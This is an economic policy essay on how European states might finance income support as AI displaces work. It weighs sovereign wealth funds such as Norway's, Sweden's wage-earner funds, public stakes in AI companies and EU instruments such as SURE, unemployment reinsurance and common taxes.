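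Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, ask why a state should arrange shared ownership of capital when people could buy shares with a basic income. One reason is that many people might save too little, and another is that a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't reach. A third is that if most people's work loses its value, those who own the machines may stop supporting everyone else, and people with shares would depend less on the owners' goodwill. Trammell and Ho think this last worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to elderly people who no longer work.

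### Norway's oil fund

Norway set up its oil fund in 1990 and paid in the first oil money in 1996. By 30 September 2026 the fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion, roughly €2 trillion, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). At the end of 2025 it was worth almost four times Norway's GDP, or about NOK 3.8 million per resident. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues*, the state had paid in NOK 5,420 billion more than it had taken out, investments had earned NOK 13,457 billion, and exchange rates accounted for the rest.

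Norway's oil fund has about 70% of its money in shares and owns parts of more than 7,000 companies. Vigsnæs and Tjoflot (2026) report in *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart* that its five largest holdings are all technology companies, including Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Norway therefore already owns a stake in AI, although it develops few leading systems itself.

Over time the government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it puts at 3% a year. In normal years it aims for about 2.7%, so that it can spend more in a recession. For 2026 the government proposed spending NOK 579.4 billion from the fund, equal to 13.1% of GDP outside the oil industry and 26.8% of state spending, according to the Norwegian Government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. For 2027 it proposed NOK 608.4 billion (Kommunal Rapport's *Dette er nøkkeltallene i statsbudsjettet*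 (2026)), and a budget deal in November added 7.4 billion (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026)).

The money Norway draws from its oil fund goes into the general budget, so a jobless Norwegian graduate benefits mainly through health care, education and other public spending. Alaska, which also built a fund from oil, pays its residents a cash dividend.

### What a country without oil would have to save

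A fund that pays out only its real return has to be this large:

> fund as % of GDP = annual payment as % of GDP ÷ real return

A fund earning a 3% return would have to equal 167% of GDP to pay out 5% of GDP each year. For Germany that is about €7.5 trillion, or €89,000 per resident. The fund would provide each resident with €223 a month, about half the graduate's housing costs.

This payment would keep its purchasing power but fall below 5% of GDP as the economy grew. To prevent that, the fund has to reinvest enough of its return to grow as fast as the economy. The formula then uses the return minus economic growth instead of the full return. With growth of 1% a year, the country needs a fund of 250% of GDP.

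| Years spent building the fund | Saving needed each year, no economic growth (fund of 167% of GDP) | Saving needed each year, 1% growth (fund of 250% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.2% of GDP | 10.3% of GDP |
| 30 | 3.5% of GDP | 6.2% of GDP |
| 40 | 2.2% of GDP | 4.2% of GDP |

Even the cheaper 30-year plan would cost Germany about €156 billion in the first year, half as much as workers and employers pay into the state pension. People would pay for three decades before the fund paid out anything.

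The result depends heavily on the return. Norway's fund earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. At that rate, and without growth, a fund of 116% of GDP would be enough. But those years were unusually good for shares, and Norway lowered its expected return from 4% to 3% in its 2018 budget. That change cut the amount a fund of a given size could safely pay out by a quarter.

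A government could borrow the money and buy the shares immediately. If it paid 1% real interest and earned a 3% real return, it would keep only 2%, so it would need to borrow 250% of GDP to pay out 5% of GDP a year. After a stock market crash, it would still owe all of that debt.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Instead of buying shares, a state can make companies hand them over. Swedish trade unions proposed this in the 1970s. Under their wage policy, workers received similar pay for similar work whether or not their employer was profitable. This held down wages at the most successful companies and left extra profits for the owners. In August 1975, Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the trade union confederation LO, and his colleagues Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond presented a solution.

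*From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022) describes a proposal under which companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 10–20% of their profits every year and give them to funds controlled by the unions. No cash would leave the company, but the existing owners' stake would shrink. At the 20% rate, a company worth 100 million kronor that earns 10 million a year would issue shares worth 2 million, about 2% of its value. If its rate of profit stayed the same, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years. For a company earning 15% a year, this would take about 23 years.

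Meidner intended this, telling a union magazine that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership". Employers saw the plan as a threat to their existence and organised mass rallies against it. The unions were divided, and white-collar confederations preferred individual accounts for employees. The Social Democratic leadership thought the proposal was unfinished. By 1978 a revised version covered only companies with more than 500 employees.

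The funds that began work in 1984 were very different. Five regional boards bought shares on the stock market with money from taxes on profits and payrolls. Most of the money came from the payroll tax, according to *Los fondos de inversión de los asalariados en Suecia* (del Rosal, 2025). Each board had to keep its votes in any listed company below 8%, and new money stopped after 1990.

In *Swedish wage-earner funds*, Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) found that the funds generally met their financial targets but gave workers little influence over companies. Westerberg, who later used the funds' own archives, concludes that they fell slightly short of the targets. The funds' boards were inexperienced, they had few good investments to choose from, and business was hostile. A centre-right government took office in 1991 and dismantled the funds. It gave their assets to research foundations and public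 venture capital funds, partly so that the Social Democrats couldn't bring the wage-earner funds back.

Historians disagree about why Meidner's plan failed. Westerberg stresses the employers' refusal to compromise, which led the Social Democrats to soften the proposal repeatedly. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* blames the centralised unions behind the plan. The two explanations are compatible, because the plan would have given power to union organisations rather than directly to employees, which made it easier to attack and less appealing to workers.

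Meidner wanted workers to receive part of the profits and also to control the companies, and the owners mainly fought the demand for control. The 1984 funds dropped the aim of control but still faced the hostility the original plan had created. They also paid no dividend to households, which probably made them easier to abolish. A government that only wants a share of AI profits should therefore avoid seeking majority stakes. But small stakes would not let it decide whether a company replaces its staff, so it would need labour law or taxes for that.

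### Public stakes in AI companies

The idea returned in the United States in 2026, with support from politicians and companies that agree on little else. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders described a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares, according to Fortune (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to Americans. The tax would immediately give the government half of each company and a strong say in how it is run, whereas Meidner's plan would have taken decades to reach a majority stake.

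AI companies have proposed milder versions. OpenAI published a plan for a public wealth fund in April. The commentator Weeks reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed less in basic income than he once did and now favoured "collective ownership" of computing power or shares. Anthropic has called for national funds to hold stakes in AI companies, according to The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. President Trump signed an executive order on a sovereign wealth fund, and his administration has bought stakes in companies such as Intel, according to the basic income campaigner Santens.

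The British magazine Prospect doubts that such a fund could replace much lost pay, because American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. That doubt seems justified. If the three companies in Sanders's bill were together worth $3 trillion, a 50% stake in them would be worth $1.5 trillion. Paying out 3% of that each year would provide $45 billion, or less than 0.4% of American wages. AI companies would have to become many times more valuable before the fund could support a large part of the population.

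European writers proposed public ownership of capital before the American debate began. *Our Common Wealth*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposed a Citizens' Wealth Fund in response to labour's falling share of national income. The fund would pay a dividend to all young people. In *California Rewrites the Welfare State While Europe Looks Away*, Sente and Duverger (2026) argue that the European left is too attached to the post-war welfare state to take the American ideas seriously. They are interested in funds that companies pay into, as in employee share schemes, and see Europe's funded pensions and tradition of negotiation between unions and employers as advantages. Employee shares would not help a graduate who has no employer. Sente and Duverger also observe that the American debate has largely ignored how such powerful companies should fit into a democracy.

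A less confrontational way to acquire shares is to ask for them in return for public help. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma et al., 2026) proposes that companies receiving major research grants, public computing power or government contracts give 1–5% of their equity to a public fund. This would be easier to defend than confiscation because companies could refuse the help. But the fund would grow slowly, and companies that don't need help would contribute nothing.

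### Starting before the profits arrive

To benefit when AI makes shares more valuable, a fund has to own them beforehand. If Germany started now and put 1% of GDP a year into a fund, the fund would hold about 11.5% of GDP after ten years, assuming a 3% return and no economic growth. By paying out 3% of its value a year, it could give each resident about €15 a month. Even if AI then tripled the value of its shares, the payment would be only €46 a month at the same payout rate.

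A government that buys shares early may not gain, because today's prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI. But if it waits until profits have risen, it will pay more for the same shares, and it might have less money to buy them with because it would collect less tax on wages.

Universal accounts face the same problem. In addition, if people may sell their shares, those who lose their jobs first will probably sell first and miss the later gains. Banning sales would prevent this, but the account would then work much like a dividend from a public fund. A one-time gift of shares would also exclude children born afterward, whereas a permanent fund would include them automatically.

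### Risk and political control

Norway shows how much a successful fund can expose a budget to the stock market. In 2025 the fund's value fell from above NOK 20,000 billion in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, then recovered. In the third quarter of 2026 it fell by NOK 670 billion, more than the government plans to spend from it in all of 2027. Investment losses made up only 278 billion of that fall. The spending rule allows the government to adjust its spending over several years. But if the fund permanently lost a third of its value, Norway would eventually have to cut its budget by about 9% or find the money elsewhere.

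A welfare state can tolerate this risk if the fund pays for only part of its spending and minimum income does not depend on the fund. A fund invested mainly in AI companies would be even riskier. One that owns shares across the whole economy could also gain if AI raised profits at banks, factories and hospital suppliers.

Politicians may be a bigger danger to a public fund than markets. A finance minister with a deficit can spend the capital, and an economics minister can make the fund rescue a failing car company. Norway tries to prevent both. Its central bank makes investment decisions independently of the finance ministry, and the fund's only policy objective is long-term saving, according to the Norwegian Government's *1 Executive summary*, from its 2026 white paper. These rules have had broad support, but they don't remove politics from the fund. In November 2025 parliament asked for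 a review of the fund's ethical rules, and the ministry introduced temporary ones.

A government that owned large stakes in domestic AI companies would face a further conflict of interest. If it received half of a company's profits, it would lose money whenever it restricted the company's products, so it might regulate them too weakly. Norway largely avoids this by owning small stakes in companies abroad.

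### Europe's small share of AI

A European version of Sanders's tax would collect much less, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Germany could tax the shares of its own AI developers, but that would bring in little and hurt companies it wants to grow.

European states can still buy foreign shares, as Norway has done. The dividends would return some of the money that Europeans pay to American AI suppliers, easing the foreign-ownership problem that makes the deficits in Bastani and colleagues' analysis much larger. But a European fund would depend on US government decisions. Slightly more than half of the Norwegian fund's benchmark index is American, and the white paper on the fund warns that other countries could treat it as an instrument of Norwegian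 foreign policy. If the United States took half the shares of an AI company for its own citizens, a European fund would lose half its stake in that company.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that imports its AI, such as Britain or an EU member. The country pays foreign owners about an eighth of its output in licence fees, and they gradually use their income to buy its capital until they own around 70% of it. Wealth taxes on residents can't reach those owners, but the country can tax AI revenue earned there or the fees as they leave. In the model, states that raise enough tax stay solvent and build a public fund from their surpluses, while a state that promises a basic income on too narrow a tax base sees its debt keep growing.

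The 70% depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. But the order of events is probably right for most of Europe, because a country without oil needs taxes that reach AI profits before it can afford to own much of the capital that earns them. A government could then invest part of that revenue in shares around the world and use the returns to top up services or a dividend.

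## What the European Union can and cannot do

If Germany alone taxed AI profits more heavily, companies could record those profits in Ireland or Luxembourg. This would be much harder if all 27 EU countries taxed them together. Common action could also help countries where many people lose their jobs at once, but the EU has limited powers over tax and welfare and very little money.

When a call centre in Leipzig closes, workers in Munich help pay its staff's unemployment benefits through their insurance contributions. This is solidarity within a member state, in which residents pay into and draw on the same schemes under laws passed by a parliament they elect. Solidarity between member states means taxpayers in one country helping people in another, but when a call centre in Košice closes, Slovak workers and taxpayers bear almost the whole cost.

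The EU budget is around 1% to 1.2% of gross national income, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026), and much of it goes to farming, regional development and research. Member states spend 27.5% of GDP on social protection. If a tenth of all earnings disappeared permanently, it would cost public finances around 2% of value added a year, almost twice the EU budget.

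### Who has to agree

Each country decides who receives its benefits, how much they get and who pays. The EU can add common rules, but the number of governments that must agree depends on the subject.

| Subject | Agreement needed among governments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Qualified majority | Limits on software that manages staff |
| Social security, and protection for dismissed workers | Unanimity | A minimum level of unemployment benefit |
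| Taxes | Unanimity | A common tax on profits |
| The EU's long-term budget | Unanimity | A larger fund for displaced workers |
| Emergency financial help | Qualified majority | Pandemic loans for short-time work |

A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also approve the long-term budget and laws on working conditions. Every member country must ratify new sources of revenue for the EU.

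Even when member states decide unanimously, the EU treaties protect each country's right to define the basic principles of its social security system and forbid common rules that would significantly upset that system's finances. The EU could not, for example, make Germany replace insurance contributions with a Danish-style tax.

EU law is stronger when people move between countries. A Slovak nurse who takes a job in Austria and later loses it can count the months she was insured in Slovakia towards an Austrian unemployment claim. The EU also limits national budget deficits to 3% of GDP, with exceptions for crises. In Bastani and colleagues' benchmark, automation would widen the deficit by more than a quarter of that limit, so EU budget rules could put more pressure on welfare spending than any EU social law.

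### Rights without a claim

In 2017 the European Parliament, the Commission and the member states proclaimed the European Pillar of Social Rights, a list of 20 principles. One principle gives workers a right to adequate social protection whatever their type of contract, and gives self-employed people the same right under comparable conditions. Others cover unemployment benefits and minimum income. The principles become enforceable only through separate laws, so a freelance translator cannot sue for a benefit under the Pillar alone.

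The Pillar has led to some binding laws, including a 2022 directive on minimum wages. Denmark challenged the directive, arguing that the EU has no power over pay. In November 2025 the EU's highest court upheld most of it but struck down two provisions that interfered directly with how countries set wages.

Under a 2019 recommendation on access to social protection, governments should make insurance compulsory for all employees and at least voluntary for self-employed people, and should let workers keep their rights when they change jobs. Governments had to submit plans, but the recommendation is not binding. A Commission review in 2023 found that most countries did not intend to close all the gaps in access.

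Following the recommendation might not help people whom German insurance misses, such as a translator who hasn't joined the voluntary scheme or a graduate who has never worked. The recommendation also doesn't cover minimum income.

### €35 million for displaced workers

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers helps to pay for retraining, job-search support and business start-ups after large layoffs. Since 2021 it has covered layoffs caused by automation as well as those caused by foreign competition. Normally at least 200 people must lose their jobs at one company and its suppliers within four months, or in the same industry and region within six months. The fund pays 60% to 85% of the cost of a support package, and the member state pays the rest. The fund does not replace ordinary unemployment benefits.

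*AI's impact on Europe's job market* (Pozzi, Kuiper and Valetto, 2025) puts the fund at €35 million a year for 2021–2027, while Schaefer puts it at €35 million "in 2026-27". The figure is an annual limit, but it has applied only since 2024. The EU's budget regulation originally allowed up to €186 million a year in 2018 prices, and in February 2024 member states cut this to €30 million a year for 2024–2027, which is about €35 million in today's money.

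Between 2007 and 2024 the fund provided roughly €700 million for about 170,000 people, or about €4,000 each. At that amount per person, €35 million would help fewer than 9,000 people a year. The table compares this with three possible numbers of displaced workers. The first is the IAB's projection that AI will eliminate 790,000 German jobs over fifteen years, and the second applies the same rate of job loss to the EU's roughly 220 million workers.

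| People displaced per year | €35 million shared equally | Cost of helping everyone at €4,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 53,000 (Germany, IAB projection) | €660 | €0.2 billion |
| 250,000 (same rate across the EU) | €140 | €1 billion |
| 11 million (5% of EU workers in one year) | €3 | €44 billion |

The fund may also have to deal with threats to jobs other than AI. Kirton-Darling (2026), in *Europe's Industrial Tsunami Demands a Quality Jobs Act*, reports a Commission warning that about half of the 2.6 million jobs in energy-intensive industries could disappear. Helping those 1.3 million people would cost €5.2 billion, almost 150 times the fund's present annual budget.

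More money would not fix the entry rule, because a payment requires a mass layoff, and firms that respond to AI by hiring fewer people may never make one.

### SURE: €98 billion in loans

In 2020 the EU showed that it could raise much larger sums quickly. Under its SURE programme, the Commission borrowed on financial markets and lent the money to governments to pay for short-time work and similar support for self-employed people. Between October 2020 and December 2022 it lent €98.4 billion to 19 countries. Italy and Spain took almost half. All 27 countries, including Germany and France, which took no loans, backed the borrowing with guarantees worth €25 billion.

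The Commission estimated that the national schemes SURE helped to finance supported 31.5 million people in 2020, almost a third of all workers in the borrowing countries. It also estimated that national support measures kept around 1.5 million people out of unemployment that year. The second estimate is for the effect of the measures, not of the loans, and most governments would probably have paid for at least some of the measures without SURE. The European Court of Auditors concluded that nobody could fully measure SURE's own effect, partly because national data were poor.

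SURE's financial benefit is easier to measure. The borrowing countries saved about €9 billion in interest because the EU could borrow more cheaply than they could. Each country has to repay its own loan, so SURE transferred very little money between countries.

A programme like SURE would suit temporary job losses. If 11 million people each drew €1,000 a month for a year, this would cost €132 billion, about a third more than SURE lent. If the jobs never returned, a loan would only postpone the cost. SURE also relied on a treaty article for exceptional events, which would be a weak legal basis for paying benefits year after year.

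### Insuring the insurers

Under unemployment reinsurance, national insurance funds would pay a premium to a European fund and receive money when unemployment in their country rose sharply. An unemployed clerk in Germany would still get her benefit from the German agency under German rules. Similarly, US states run their own unemployment insurance, but the federal government lends to those that run out of money and shares the cost of extended benefits. Ursula von der Leyen promised a European scheme before she became Commission president in 2019, but the Commission has never proposed one.

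Suppose a country has a labour force of 10 million and its unemployment rate jumps from 6% to 10% and stays there. The fund pays half the cost of benefits for unemployment more than 1 percentage point above the country's average over the previous five years. Benefits cost €12,000 a year per unemployed person.

| Year | Five-year average | Unemployment rate above which the fund pays | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
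| 1 | 6.0% | 7.0% | €1.80 billion |
| 2 | 6.8% | 7.8% | €1.32 billion |
| 3 | 7.6% | 8.6% | €0.84 billion |
| 4 | 8.4% | 9.4% | €0.36 billion |
| 5 | 9.2% | 10.2% | €0 |

The country receives €4.3 billion in total. If every country suffered such a shock once in twenty years, an average premium of about €216 million a year would cover it. At an average wage of €35,000, that is less than 0.1% of total pay.

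This design compares each country's unemployment with its own past level, so a country with constantly high unemployment receives nothing. This prevents countries with low unemployment from permanently subsidising the others, which is the usual objection. The worry that governments would put off reforms is also weaker, because they still pay most of the cost and the help soon ends.

But for the same reason, reinsurance fails when people lose paid work for good. If the country went on paying benefits to everyone, the extra 4 points of unemployment would cost it €24 billion over the five years, and the fund would cover less than a fifth of that. After that it would cover nothing, because the scheme would treat 10% unemployment as normal. It would also pay nothing if workers kept their jobs while income shifted to capital. A scheme that covered these cases would have to transfer money for as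 long as the losses lasted, which is what its opponents fear.

### Would AI hit countries at different times?

Common insurance works best when countries need it at different times, which is plausible because AI adoption varies enough between them. Goodger and colleagues consider Belgium, Denmark and Sweden the best placed, because more of their exposed workers are likely to benefit than to lose out, unlike in Greece and Italy. But Denmark could still need help first, because its firms have adopted AI faster. If a few widely used AI agents displaced office workers everywhere in the same year, every country would claim at once. The fund could then borrow for them all, as the EU did through SURE, but it could not spread the loss among them.

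Member states may find it easier to agree now, while nobody knows who will need the money. Once it is clear that Italy will probably claim and Sweden won't, Swedish taxpayers will see their premium as a transfer to Italy.

One country's spending also benefits others. When Slovakia supports its jobless call-centre workers, some of their spending goes to firms in Austria. Pozzi and colleagues cite an estimate that spillovers between countries accounted for about 40% of the economic impact of the EU's main pandemic recovery fund. A government that counts only the benefits at home may therefore spend too little.

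Consent is the harder question, because a German worker can vote against a government that makes German benefits too generous but has no vote on Greek benefits. Greek voters may not want Berlin to attach conditions to the money. In 2009 the German constitutional court ruled that national parliaments must keep substantial control over taxes, spending and social policy. Reinsurance with fixed premiums and automatic payments fits this ruling more easily than an EU welfare budget would, because national parliaments would approve the rules once and keep setting benefits themselves.

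### Common taxes

The strongest reason for the EU to act is that companies can shift profits between countries. Suppose a country raises its tax on profits from 20% to 25%. If companies respond by recording a fifth of their profits elsewhere, the country gains nothing, because 25% of 80 equals 20% of 100. A low-tax neighbour may collect revenue on profits earned from customers in the first country. If that neighbour contributes to a common fund, some of the money returns to where companies earned it.

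Member states have found it hard to agree on company tax. The Commission first proposed a common base for it in 2011, and they have still not agreed on one. They did agree in 2022 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, after Poland and then Hungary held it up. The minimum limits tax competition but leaves plenty of room for it above 15%.

Negotiations over the EU budget for 2028–2034 also include a new tax. In November, European Council president António Costa proposed a 3% levy on digital services in place of a contested charge on companies, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). ABC News reports that the levy could raise €5 billion a year. That is about 0.1% of what member states spend on social protection. The levy would apply to online advertising and income from user data, so it apparently would not cover a German insurer's subscription to an AI service. The Irish prime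 minister opposes the levy, and his government could block it on its own.

Costa's proposed budget would total about €1.78 trillion over seven years, roughly 10% less than the Commission wanted. National contributions would rise from 0.80% to 0.82% of national income on average, and 14% of the money for national and regional plans would have to support social goals, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026).

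Even this small increase is too much for some governments. A special summit ended on 27 November without agreement. *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a split between seven "frugal" countries, most of which pay in more than they receive, and 17 that want to protect farm and regional funding. Chancellor Merz wants a smaller budget and no new EU debt. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. A large, permanent European benefit fund has little chance while governments are this divided.

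### The AI Social Compact and the Quality Jobs Act

The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, published Pozzi and colleagues' proposal for an "AI Social Compact" in July 2025. The compact would combine income support for displaced workers with career advice and retraining, possibly by expanding the Adjustment Fund. The training would cover the use of AI and skills that AI is less likely to replace, such as nursing and plumbing. Pozzi and colleagues also propose building data centres in regions that have missed out on digital investment.

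The proposal addresses a gap, since the EU regulates AI and promotes its use but has no plan for people who lose work to it. But it specifies neither an amount of money nor who would qualify. Data centres employ few people once they are running. Goodger and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Compact, acknowledge that large retraining programmes have a mixed record and often restore little of the lost pay.

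The Quality Jobs Act is further along. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) lists five areas the Commission has considered: AI and algorithmic management at work, health and safety, subcontracting, support during economic transitions, and enforcement. Pape notes that the Commission may not propose new measures in all of them. The proposal is due on 15 December, according to *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (Teraz.sk, 2026). Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text.

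IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that the European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules, including a right to training during working hours. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied in Brussels for limits on subcontracting, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW. Swedish employers want the EU to respect national labour market models, their adviser Lilliehöök writes in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?* The Act could give the clerk more say over how her employer introduces AI, and perhaps training before her job disappears, but it is not designed to pay her a benefit afterwards.

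### A unit to track AI's effect on jobs

Goodger and Wierzbicka want a permanent unit in the Commission's employment department to track AI's effect on work. It would publish live data instead of occasional reports, and AI companies would have to give researchers access to their usage records. The Commission has promised an expert group that would develop scenarios and early-warning tools, but the group might not collect data itself.

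Goodger and colleagues would add quarterly figures from every country and "stress tests" of welfare finances. Regulators already run such tests on banks to calculate whether they could survive a severe recession. A welfare test for Slovakia might estimate how long its unemployment insurance could keep paying if 5% of workers lost their jobs, or how much revenue the state would lose if the labour share fell by 5 percentage points.

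Much of this needs neither a new tax nor unanimous agreement, so the EU could do it soon. The main difficulty is getting the usage data, since AI companies would probably resist sharing commercially sensitive records. The unit could begin by tracking junior vacancies and hiring, which governments can measure without the companies' help.
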